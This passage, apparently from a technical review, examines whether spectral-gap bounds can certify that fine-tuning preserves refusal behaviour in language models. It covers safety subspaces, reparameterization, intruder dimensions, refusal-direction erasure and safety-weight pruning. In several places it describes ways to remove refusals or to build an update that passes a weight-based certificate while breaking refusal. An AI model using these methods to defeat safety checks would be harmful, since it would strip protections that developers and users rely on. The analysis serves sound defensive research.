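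Some papers use gradients instead. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) takes a single safety example, computes the gradient of its loss with respect to each weight matrix, and finds that a few singular values dominate. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that safety gradients have low rank. This is partly because the gradient for a linear layer is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so a 20-token example cannot produce a rank above 20. Applying the theorem also requires knowing how much the gradient changes as the weights move, and ‖ΔW‖ alone doesn't determine that. If the leading directions of the gradient rotate, the model would need a different change to its weights to refuse more reliably, but it may still refuse.

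A fourth candidate is a matrix built from activations, the vectors that a model computes inside its layers. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) build one for guard models, which screen prompts for other models. They record the activations at the last token of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and subtract each group's mean. They stack the results with 32 copies of γΔμ to form a matrix A, where Δμ is the difference between the two means and γ = 5. They define the safety subspace as the span of the 32 leading right singular vectors of A.

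The multiplier γ partly determines the gap. The extra rows add 32 × 25 = 800 times ΔμΔμᵀ to AᵀA, so the largest singular value is at least 28 times the length of Δμ. A larger γ widens the first gap, between the first and second singular values, without any change to the model. But it also magnifies every shift in Δμ that fine-tuning causes, so for large γ the bound depends only on the size of that shift relative to Δμ. The gap at the cut-off, between the 32nd and 33rd singular values, depends mostly on how activations vary across individual prompts. Because the lists contain repeats (38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct harmless ones), A has at most 37 + 19 + 1 = 57 nonzero singular values. A rotation means the activations on these prompts vary in different directions, but the model's verdicts may stay the same if later layers have adapted.

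A fifth candidate is WC, which weights W by the inputs it receives on harmful prompts. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines C = XXᵀ, where the columns of X are these inputs. Its fine-tuning method, GuardSpace, computes the singular value decomposition of WC, freezes the leading components and trains only the 128 smallest. Fine-tuning changes WC by ΔW·C, so an update that acts only on input directions absent from harmful prompts leaves WC unchanged. If the leading left singular vectors of WC rotate, the layer's strongest outputs on harmful prompts point in new directions. This is more closely related to refusal than a rotation of W's singular vectors, although the model's response still depends on later layers.

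GuardSpace also uses C to define a null space, spanned by the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. In practice, this usually requires another cut-off. X has a column for every token, so 520 prompts of 20 tokens each give 10,400 columns, while many matrices in a 7-billion-parameter model have only 4,096 input dimensions. Unless the columns fail to span the input space, C has no eigenvalues that are exactly zero, and someone has to decide which are small enough to ignore.

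The last candidate is the Fisher information matrix, F = E[ggᵀ], where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a response with respect to the model's parameters. For a small update, flattened into a vector Δθ, the expected KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. Springer and colleagues compute F on prompts that test a skill, such as refusal, and treat its d leading eigenvectors as the directions to which that skill is most sensitive. Because F would have 16.8 million rows for a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, they compress each matrix's gradients to 4,096 random combinations and estimate F from 100 safe completions. If each completion supplies one gradient, the estimate has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so part of the drop in its spectrum is due to the sample size alone.

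Springer and colleagues' theory requires λ_d to be at least some λ and all later eigenvalues to sum to at most ε, which implies a gap of at least λ − ε whenever λ > ε. Bounding how far the leading eigenvectors rotate also requires knowing how quickly F changes as the weights move, which the theory handles with a smoothness assumption. If these eigenvectors rotate, refusal has become sensitive to different weight changes. An update along them could destroy refusal without rotating them.

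### Where to cut the spectrum

Most of these papers don't choose k by looking for a gap. Hossain and colleagues fix k at 32. Ponkshe and colleagues set it between 1% and 99% of the matrix's smaller dimension in some experiments. In others, they take the smallest k that captures a given share of the energy, the sum of the squared singular values. *Safety at One Shot* uses energy shares as evidence of low rank, and *LSSF* (2026), a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning, uses an entropy computed from the singular values.

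A rank k chosen to capture 90% of the energy may not fall at a spectral gap. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 20 and ten of 4. The total energy is 20² + 10 × 4² = 560, and reaching 90% takes eight singular values. But the eighth and ninth are both 4, so the gap at k = 8 is zero and the top-eight subspace is not unique. The gaps are at k = 1, which captures 71% of the energy, and at k = 11, which captures all of it.

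When the singular values decay smoothly, the gaps between consecutive values are small, so the bound covers only small updates. The gaps of a matrix with n singular values add up to σ₁ − σₙ, so for n = 4,096 the average gap is at most σ₁/4,095. Suppose the singular values fall as σₖ = σ₁/√k. Capturing 90% of the energy then takes 1,683 directions, and the gap there is about σ₁/138,000. With that gap, the original-gap bound guarantees a largest sine below 0.1 only for updates up to about σ₁/2,800,000. At k = 100 the limit rises to σ₁/40,000, but the subspace captures only 58% of the energy.

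Large gaps do occur where a few singular values stand apart from the rest. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) predict how strong a LoRA update must be to create a leading singular vector nearly orthogonal to all the original ones. They could base the prediction on either the largest singular value or the edge of the bulk that remains after removing isolated outliers. In the attention output matrices of the language model OLMo-2, the largest singular value was 3.7 times the bulk edge. Using the bulk edge instead raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds for that model from 0.33 to 0.82.

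The theorem holds for every k at once, so a checker can inspect the spectrum and pick the k with the largest gap. But the certificate also needs evidence that refusal depends on the chosen subspace. A subspace of one or two outlier directions may have a large gap but contribute too little to refusal, while one large enough to contain every relevant direction may end where the spectrum declines smoothly, leaving only a small gap.

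An exception sometimes helps when several singular values are nearly equal but far from all others. Their individual vectors can turn freely within the cluster, while the cluster's span stays almost fixed. With singular values 5, 4.99 and 1, for example, an update that mixes the first two directions with strength 0.005 turns each by 22.5 degrees but leaves their common plane unchanged. For any update of that size, the original-gap bound limits the sine of the plane's rotation angle to 2 × 0.005/3.99, or 0.0025. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) compares whole subspaces instead of single eigenvectors for this reason.

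A small gap therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning left safety intact. As in the two-by-two example, the large turn barely changes the matrix's outputs. That small change could be harmless on one prompt but flip a nearly tied token on another.

### Same function, different gaps

Most current language models use gated feed-forward layers, which compute

f(x) = W_down(s(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and s(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), applied to each entry. Multiply row j of the up-projection W_up by c, and divide column j of the down-projection W_down by c. The j-th entry inside the brackets grows by a factor of c, the down-projection shrinks it again, and f(x) is the same for every x. As Li and Shen (2026) write in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, each hidden channel can have its own nonzero factor.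 The gate cannot take part, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, because s does not scale with its input. For example, s(1) is 0.73, but s(2) is 1.76 and not 1.46.

Now let W_up be diagonal with entries 3 and 2, and W_down diagonal with entries 4 and 1. For x = (1, 1) and gate values of 0.5, the output is (6, 1). With c = 10 for the first channel, the diagonals become (30, 2) and (0.4, 1), and the output is still (6, 1). Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries of W_up. In the rescaled network, the same fine-tuning adds 0.1c in the first row and 0.1 in the second. The table applies the bound 2‖ΔW‖/δ₁ to W_up:

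| Factor c | Singular values of W_up | Gap | Leading input direction | Norm of update | Bound on the sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30, 2 | 28 | first axis | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 3, 2 | 1 | first axis | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.1, 2 | 0.1 | first axis | 0.1 | 2 (vacuous) |
| 2/3 | 2, 2 | 0 | undefined | 0.1 | none |
| 1/3 | 2, 1 | 1 | second axis | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Every row describes the same two networks, before and after fine-tuning. The theorem is correct in each row, but the "leading direction" it applies to depends on which weights are used to represent the network. Widening one matrix's gap can also eliminate another's. With c = 4, the gap of W_up rises to 10, but both singular values of W_down become 1, so its gap is zero.

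The singular vectors can also turn by smaller angles. If W_up is instead the matrix from the opening section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), doubling its first row widens the gap from 2 to 3.6 and turns the leading input direction by 12 degrees. The problem arises when rows are multiplied by different factors. Multiplying the whole matrix by one factor would not change the bound, because the update and the gap would scale together.

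Attention layers allow even more freedom. Each attention head applies a value projection W_V to its input and then an output projection W_O, so these matrices affect the head's contribution only through the product W_O W_V. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_V by MW_V and W_O by W_O M⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged. A typical head has 128 internal dimensions, so M has 128² = 16,384 entries to choose.

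This freedom is enough to give W_V any spectral gaps we choose. Write the singular value decomposition as W_V = UΣVᵀ, assume that all 128 singular values are positive, and choose M = TΣ⁻¹Uᵀ with any invertible T. Then MW_V = TVᵀ, which has the same singular values as T. If T is the identity, all of them are 1 and every gap below k = 128 is zero. If T is diagonal with first entry 100 and all others 1, the first gap is 99. Only the span of all 128 input directions stays fixed.

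Query and key projections can also be changed in some ways without affecting attention scores, because the scores depend only on the inner products of queries and keys. Many models restrict these changes by rotating queries and keys according to the token's position, but multiplying the queries by a nonzero constant and dividing the keys by it still leaves the scores the same. In models where several query heads share one key head and one value head, those query heads must all use the same constant.

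Even what counts as a single weight matrix is partly a matter of convention. A normalization layer usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before the next weight matrix acts. Li and Shen multiply these gains into that matrix, which leaves the function unchanged but alters the matrix's singular values. They can then rotate the coordinates that all layers use to exchange information by any orthogonal matrix and adjust the weights to compensate. This rotation preserves the gaps and the model's output, but it can turn an activation subspace by 90 degrees.

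*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) lists compression tools that make these changes by equalizing weight ranges between layers, moving scale from activations into weights, or rotating internal coordinates. Anyone who subtracts a base model from an aligned one must therefore check that nobody has rescaled only one of them. In the example above, rescaling by a factor of 10 in only one model would put an entry of 27 in the difference for W_up, even though the two models behave identically.

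Kim found only mild imbalance in eight public encoder and vision models as released, where balancing paired attention projections required factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Decisions based on gradient sizes can still depend heavily on the coordinates. In one test, Kim wrote a sentiment classifier in two equivalent ways and removed the 22 attention heads with the smallest gradients from each version. The selections differed in four heads, and accuracy afterward was 51% for one version and 95% for the other. The test used deliberate rescaling and concerned gradient norms rather than singular subspaces, but methods that extract a safety subspace from raw weight gradients have the same ambiguity.

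### Can a convention fix the gap?

Bounding whole clusters of singular values handles near-ties, but the result still depends on the choice of coordinates, because rescaling can create or split a cluster. At c = 0.7 in the table, the singular values are 2.1 and 2, which form one cluster. Their singular vectors span the whole plane, which cannot rotate, so the bound holds but certifies nothing. At c = 10, the same network's two singular values are well separated, so they no longer form a cluster.

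A canonical scaling works better. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that among all versions (cA, B/c) of a pair of nonzero matrices with c > 0, exactly one gives the two matrices equal Frobenius norms. The same calculation works for each channel of a feed-forward layer. In the example, the first channel has lengths 3 and 4, which both become √12, and the second has lengths 2 and 1, which both become √2. Every row of the table then gives the same pair of matrices, each with singular values 3.46 and 1.41 and a gap of 2.05. A checker has to rescale the fine-tuned model with the factors computed from the original, because balancing the two models separately would add differences that ΔW doesn't contain.

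This makes the gap well defined but not meaningful. Under another reasonable convention, which gives every row of W_up length 1, both singular values in the example are 1, so the gap is zero instead of 2.05. Refusal behavior gives no reason to prefer either value. Kim makes a similar point about choosing attention heads. Balancing made the choice consistent in every test, but removing the chosen heads could still hurt accuracy.

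For attention heads, one scale factor per pair is not enough, since M can be any invertible matrix. It is simpler to analyze the product W_O W_V, which does not depend on M. Its singular values and their gaps are therefore the same however the product is factored into W_O and W_V.

For a down-projection, the covariance-weighted construction can gain some of the same independence by replacing GuardSpace's WC with WX, the layer's outputs on the sampled prompts. Rescaling the hidden channels changes both W and its inputs X, and the two changes cancel in WX. They do not cancel in WC, because C contains X twice. The result still depends on the choice of prompts and of k.

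Bounding the change in function directly avoids the gap altogether. If fine-tuning changes only W_up, and g = s(W_gate x) denotes the gate values, the output of the feed-forward layer changes by W_down(g ⊙ ΔW_up x). In the example this is (0.2, 0.05), with length 0.21, for every c. An upper bound that doesn't depend on c either is

‖x‖ · Σⱼ |gⱼ| · ‖row j of ΔW_up‖ · ‖column j of W_down‖,

since each row grows by the factor that shrinks the matching column. It gives 0.35 here. Multiplying operator norms carelessly would bring the ambiguity back: ‖W_down‖‖ΔW_up‖ is 0.4 for c = 1, but 1 for c = 10 and 1.2 for c = 1/3.

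Rescaling the parameters also changes the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, eigenvectors and gaps, but not the predicted change in the outputs, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, as long as Δθ and F use the same coordinates. This prediction is an approximation for small updates, while the feed-forward bound holds exactly for one layer and one input. Both count every change in the output, including changes unrelated to refusal.

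## Do the bounds say anything at the size of real updates?

Xie and Alanwar tested the classical bound on LoRA updates of the size that ordinary training produces. The original-gap bound limits the sine to less than 1, and so rules something out, only when the norm of the update is below half the spectral gap. Before any run, they wrote into their analysis code a requirement that at least 30% of the weight matrices meet this condition. None of the 9,840 matrices they scanned met it.

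The matrices came from 18 LoRA updates, or adapters, on seven models. Four are ordinary transformers with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2). The others are Mamba, which has no attention layers, OLMoE, with 64 parallel "expert" networks in each layer, and FLAN-T5-XL, with a separate encoder and decoder. The researchers trained two adapters per model on mathematics problems, at ranks 16 and 256, and two more each for Llama and Qwen on general instructions. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The two OLMoE adapters account for 6,272 of the 9,840 matrices, but the count was zero for every other model too.

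Xie and Alanwar write the condition as an update norm below gap_K/2 but do not define gap_K or give K. The gap is presumably σ_K − σ_K₊₁, and elsewhere they use K = 16, 64 and 256. So the result doesn't cover every k that a checker could pick, and a matrix with one isolated large singular value might still pass at k = 1. They also fully fine-tuned two models but report no Wedin result for them.

### One layer in numbers

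The paper reports no gaps for individual layers, so the numbers here are illustrative. The example uses a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with singular values σₖ = 10/√k, so the largest is 10 and the 16th is 2.5. The LoRA update has an operator norm of 5, and the full fine-tuning update has an operator norm of 0.05. Relative to the threshold derived below, these sizes are roughly what Xie and Alanwar measured on Qwen.

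| k | Gap δₖ | Largest norm allowed, δₖ/2 | Bound on the sine, norm 5 | Bound on the sine, norm 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 3.4 | 0.034 |
| 16 | 0.075 | 0.037 | 134 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 0.0097 | 0.0048 | 1,036 | 10 |
| 256 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 8,216 | 82 |

For the LoRA update, the bound is vacuous at every k because even the widest gap is too narrow. For the smaller update, the bound is not vacuous up to k = 13, but it guarantees a sine below 0.1 only for k = 1 and k = 2.

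These bounds allow for the worst-case update, which acts entirely between the k-th and (k+1)-th singular directions. For a rank-one update of norm 5 in random directions, the component between those two is typically about 5/4,096, or 0.0012. That is a sixtieth of the gap at k = 16.

### How far the leading directions really turn

Measured rotations are often small even where the bound is vacuous. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, computed the principal angles between the leading subspaces of Qwen3-8B before and after different kinds of training, mostly on mathematics. In a representative layer, the angles exceeded 10 degrees after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. They were about 1 degree after on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades each token of the student's own answers, and below 0.5 degrees after reinforcement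 learning with checkable rewards. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, had found that reinforcement learning rotates these subspaces less than supervised fine-tuning does. Even supervised fine-tuning changed the singular values by only about 0.1%.

Some large updates hardly rotate the leading singular vector. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found matrices in which this vector stayed in place even though the update's largest singular value was about as large as the original matrix's. The update pointed in the same direction as the vector and so reinforced it. For an update this large, the original-gap bound is at least about 2.

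In some LoRA models, though, the leading subspace has turned a great deal, and then no sharper theorem could certify otherwise.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of fine-tuned matrices with those of the originals. Each leading vector closely matched an original one after full fine-tuning, but some matched none after LoRA. They call a vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, they found intruders among the ten leading vectors for LoRA ranks up to at least 256. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even with lenient thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. *VeFA* (2025) also reports intruders in the smaller RoBERTa-large on several language tasks.

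An intruder among the k leading vectors pushes an original direction out of the leading subspace. If the intruder points in a generic direction, it lies almost entirely outside the old subspace, so the largest sine is close to 1 even if the other k − 1 directions have hardly moved.

Intruders contribute to forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues showed this by shrinking the top intruder in each matrix and leaving the rest of the update unchanged. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting the intruders to 30% of their size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. When they shrank original singular vectors of similar size instead, forgetting got worse. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) limited the whole adapter by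 capping its singular values at a quantile of the original matrix's, and found less forgetting than with ordinary LoRA.

### The strength at which an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar use the singular values of the original matrix W to predict how strong an update must be to create an intruder. Their calculation is simplest when W is square and the update is a rank-one matrix θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and θ is the strength.

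Let aᵢ be the component of u along the i-th left singular vector of W, and bᵢ the component of v along the i-th right one. Suppose that W + θuvᵀ has a singular value λ that W does not have, with left and right singular vectors y and z. Written in the singular directions of W, the equations that define them are

λyᵢ = σᵢzᵢ + θ(v·z)aᵢ and λzᵢ = σᵢyᵢ + θ(u·y)bᵢ.

We can solve each pair for yᵢ and zᵢ. Adding up aᵢyᵢ and bᵢzᵢ over all i then gives back u·y and v·z, which cancel and leave

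(1/θ − X)² = Φᵤ Φᵥ,

where

- Φᵤ = Σ aᵢ² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²),
- Φᵥ = Σ bᵢ² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²),
- X = Σ aᵢbᵢ σᵢ/(λ² − σᵢ²).

This is the secular equation. It is exact for any rank-one update, including a malicious one, but it requires the directions u and v.

The prediction replaces those directions with an assumption of generic position, meaning that u and v are no more aligned with some singular vectors of W than with others. If W has n rows, every aᵢ² and bᵢ² is then about 1/n. The products aᵢbᵢ have random signs, so X is close to zero. Both Φᵤ and Φᵥ become

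φ(λ) = (1/n) Σ λ/(λ² − σᵢ²),

and the secular equation reduces to φ(λ) = 1/θ.

Above σ₁, φ(λ) falls steadily as λ grows, so a strong update has its solution well above the old spectrum, where a new leading direction appears, while a weak update's solution is too close to σ₁ for a new direction to separate. The critical strength is θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), with z₀ set slightly above σ₁ because the first term of the sum is infinite at σ₁ itself, which would make the threshold zero for any matrix. The exact distance is a choice that affects the result. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ typically changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the ordinary transformers and Mamba.

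A trained adapter's critical scale, s* = θ̄/‖ΔW‖, is the factor by which one would have to multiply the update to create an intruder. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already contain one. In the illustrative layer, with z₀ 1% above σ₁, θ̄ is about 10 and s* is about 2 for the LoRA update. This θ̄ is about 270 times the norm that the Wedin condition allows at k = 16, because θ̄ depends on the whole spectrum rather than one gap.

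Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved the underlying theorem in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011): as the matrices grow without limit, a singular value separates from the rest exactly when the update's strength exceeds the threshold. They assume that the update's directions are random and independent of W, and that W has no isolated singular values above its main spectrum. But trained updates depend on W, and trained matrices often have such outliers. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the formula holds for a real adapter, so its predictions need to be tested.

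### How accurate is the prediction?

To measure the true threshold, Xie and Alanwar multiplied each adapter by 25 factors spanning two orders of magnitude. They recorded the first factor at which one of the ten leading singular vectors had a cosine below 0.5 with every original vector. On average across the 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices.

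That result is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the adapter's median measured threshold for every matrix scores 83%, although this guess requires the measurements it is meant to predict. The formula's main advantage is that it distinguishes between matrices before any training. Given one matrix that contains an intruder and one that doesn't, it ranks them correctly about 89% of the time. A version that averages two definitions of the spectrum's upper edge came within a factor of two for 98% of matrices, and for 99.7% on six adapters trained by other people.

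Intruders usually appeared at a lower strength than predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, so the predictions err on the unsafe side. Across 53 adapters, half the matrices contained an intruder by 0.85 of the predicted threshold, and for the Mistral adapters, half did by 0.61. Much of the discrepancy disappears if the calculation uses the measured directions of the update and allows for several strong directions per adapter. So trained updates depart from generic position even when no one is trying to evade a check.

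Models also differ greatly in how close ordinary training brings them to the threshold. At rank 256, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's matrices, in 8 to 17% of Qwen's and Llama's, in 45% of Mamba's and in 91% of Mistral's. OLMo-2 failed the Wedin condition everywhere even though it had no intruders.

The threshold also predicts when a model starts to lose general ability. The researchers measured this by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 39 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 39 tokens. For Llama's rank-256 mathematics adapter, the median measured threshold was 1.74 times the trained strength. Perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that and 15,562 at four times. For Qwen's rank-16 instruction adapter, the median threshold was 3.80 times the trained strength,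 and perplexity at the same three multiples was 6.7, 6.8 and 7.8.

Across 16 adapters, perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value at 0.8 to 2.3 times the median threshold. The strength at which this happened and the median threshold had a rank correlation of 0.86. In a second batch, some adapters reached that perplexity level earlier relative to the threshold, including one on Gemma-2-9B that reached it at 0.28 of the median threshold.

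### Equal norms in different places

Xie and Alanwar found that the damage from an update of a given size depended on which matrices received it. They tested Mistral's rank-256 adapter at twice its trained strength. When they changed only the 221 matrices above their predicted thresholds, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340. When they put the same total Frobenius norm into the matrices below their thresholds, perplexity rose to 39.

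The difference in group size complicates this comparison. Mistral has 224 matrices of this kind, and the second group contained only three. Each of the three took far more than its usual share of the change, which the researchers acknowledge can push a matrix past its own threshold. The experiment shows that a limit on total norm cannot predict the damage, but it doesn't separate the effect of crossing the threshold from the effect of changing 221 matrices instead of three. Qwen's split was more balanced, at 143 and 53 matrices, and its perplexity increases were much closer, at 4.20 and 2.69.

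Whether an update produces intruders depends on its direction as well as its location. Xie and Alanwar added artificial updates with equal Frobenius norms to about 24 of Qwen's matrices. Concentrated updates in generic directions produced intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength, while updates aligned with the leading singular vectors produced none at any strength. Spreading an update evenly over 16 generic directions tripled the strength needed to produce them.

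### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Full fine-tuning spreads its update over many directions, roughly 385 in Qwen and 345 in Llama when Xie and Alanwar trained them on the same data for the same number of steps. The median strength of the largest component outside the leading singular directions was 0.005 of the threshold in Qwen and 0.008 in Llama. All 420 matrices were below the threshold, and intruders appeared in at most 0.5% of them.

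An update spread evenly over 385 directions has an operator norm about 20 times smaller than its Frobenius norm (√385 ≈ 19.6), while an update in a single direction has an operator norm equal to its Frobenius norm. Spreading can therefore explain at most about a 20-fold difference in operator norm between updates of equal Frobenius norm. But Qwen's rank-16 instruction adapter was at roughly a quarter of its threshold, about 50 times the fraction for full fine-tuning. The rest of the difference must come from full fine-tuning having a smaller total update, or from leaving out the part of its update along the leading directions.

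Staying below the threshold does not mean that refusals survive, since full fine-tuning can weaken them too.

### What this gives a certificate

A developer could use s* to screen adapters, which takes one singular value decomposition per matrix. This screen would have flagged the Mistral adapter. When Xie and Alanwar retrained that adapter with its strength capped at 0.7 of each matrix's threshold, fine-tuning raised perplexity by 1.77 instead of 4.71. Scaling all matrices down by the same factor worked about as well.

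A certificate has to hold for every update that passes, and this one would not. In the illustrative layer, suppose a rank-256 LoRA reverses the sign of the 16th to the 271st singular components of W. The update's norm is 2 × 2.5 = 5, so s* is about 2 and the adapter passes. The singular values stay the same, no singular subspace rotates and no intruder appears. Yet the layer's output along 256 directions now has the opposite sign. If refusal depends on some of those directions, it may fail, and an attacker who can choose the weights can search for such an update.

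Perplexity on Wikipedia text is also a poor measure of refusal, because a model can write fluently while complying with harmful requests. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports a small study of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which some adapters learned to prefer harmful answers over harmless ones, and others to prefer unhelpful answers over helpful ones. In a pilot with six adapters, the two kinds had the same norms after equal numbers of training steps. In the main experiment, the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 15.3% for those trained to prefer unhelpful answers and 11.2% for those trained on ordinary good answers.

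A classifier that also used the shape and direction of the updates separated the two kinds perfectly, but the test set had only a few adapters. It failed on adapters that Paul had built directly from activation differences instead of training them. It rated all of them healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences, even though the models using them could no longer produce coherent text.

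## Is there a subspace that holds safety behavior?

The argument that a small update leaves refusals unchanged assumes that the protected subspace holds the safety behavior. Since 2024, researchers have found single directions and small sets of weights whose removal stops a model from refusing, but these findings are not enough for a certificate.

### Necessary, sufficient and exclusive

A subspace is necessary for refusal if removing it stops refusal. It is sufficient if every update that does not change it also leaves refusal intact, and exclusive if changing it affects nothing except refusal. A certificate requires sufficiency, at least for all updates within the certified radius. It does not require exclusivity, though exclusivity matters to a developer who wants to freeze the subspace without hampering fine-tuning.

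A small example shows how easy it is to mistake necessity for sufficiency. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two internal signals, a and b, exceeds 1.5. Harmful requests produce a = 1 and b = 1, and harmless ones produce a = 0 and b = 0.6. Deleting a on harmful requests lowers the sum to 1, so the model complies. Adding 1 to a on harmless requests raises the sum to 1.6, so the model refuses. Both experiments suggest that a controls refusal. But if fine-tuning lowers b to 0.4 on harmful requests, the sum is 1.4 and the model complies, even though a has not changed.

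### A refusal direction in the activations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both kinds of experiment on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They worked in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and several token positions, and kept the difference that worked best on held-out prompts. Let r̂ be the unit vector in that direction. Erasing the component along r̂, by replacing every activation x with x − r̂r̂ᵀx, made the models answer harmful requests they normally refuse. Adding the difference at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga.

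Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient, but they use "sufficient" to mean that adding the direction is enough to cause a refusal. Signal a in the example is also sufficient in this sense.

Whether the direction was necessary for refusal also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. With the direction erased from Llama-2 70B, a standard set of harmful requests succeeded 62.9% of the time without the model's default system prompt, but only 4.4% of the time with it. Something other than the direction apparently kept the model refusing most requests under that prompt.

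Erasing the direction affected little besides refusal. Llama-3 70B's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 91.2 to 90.8. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell more, from 61.8 to 59.5. Arditi and colleagues note that some TruthfulQA topics, such as conspiracy theories, are close to those that models refuse to discuss.

The same erasure also works as an edit to the weights, so the perturbation bounds apply to it. The edit replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, a rank-one update with operator norm ‖Wᵀr̂‖. For the illustrative layer from the previous section, with singular values 10/√k, this norm is about 0.47 if r̂ is equally aligned with all the singular vectors. That is a tenth of the size of the LoRA update considered there. The original-gap bound limits the sine of the leading direction's rotation angle to 0.32, and the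 direction actually turns by only about one degree. An edit that removes refusal could therefore pass a check on the leading singular direction of each matrix.

Later work found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. Each cone consists of the combinations, with non-negative weights, of a set of perpendicular vectors, and every direction in it controls refusal. Their directions also had fewer side effects. Erasing the averaged direction lowered Qwen2.5 14B's TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while erasing an optimized one lowered it only to 67.9. Whether a direction seems to affect only refusal therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

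Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions aren't always independent. Erasing one can change how strongly later layers express another, because those layers are nonlinear. Protecting one direction from fine-tuning therefore doesn't protect the others, and we can't determine whether two directions interact from a geometric measure such as a principal angle.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a different direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Erasing one direction leaves other components of refusal in place. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for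 harmfulness, read at the tokens of the request, from one for refusal, read at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal even though the activations still mark the request as harmful. A certificate that protected only the harmfulness direction would miss this kind of failure.

### Small regions of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that safety behavior depends on in Llama-2 7B and 13B. They scored each weight on its importance for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then selected those important only for refusals. Removing less than 3% of the 7B model's weights, chosen this way, raised the attack success rate to close to 100%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5.

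They did the same with directions in each layer's output. They took the six leading safety directions, subtracted whatever these shared with the 96 leading directions for ordinary instructions, and removed what was left. Attack success on plain requests rose from zero to 71%, while accuracy stayed at 0.58. Without the subtraction, removing only the first safety direction cut accuracy to 0.38. So the most important directions for refusal were also important for other tasks, and the separation came from discarding the shared part. The researchers also searched over many cut-offs, so these are among the cleanest separations available.

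Wei and colleagues then tested something close to sufficiency. They froze the weights that mattered most for safety and fine-tuned the rest of the 7B model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. These are the attack success rates on plain harmful requests:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
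| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. They tested only one model, and they froze individual weights because freezing whole directions is harder with their method. But frozen weights don't change, so a bound on how far the protected weights move could not have given more protection.

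The weights with the lowest safety scores also affected safety. Removing some of them made the model slightly more resistant to attacks that manipulate decoding. If a subspace were sufficient, removing such low-scoring weights should make no difference to safety.

### Low-rank gradients and repairs

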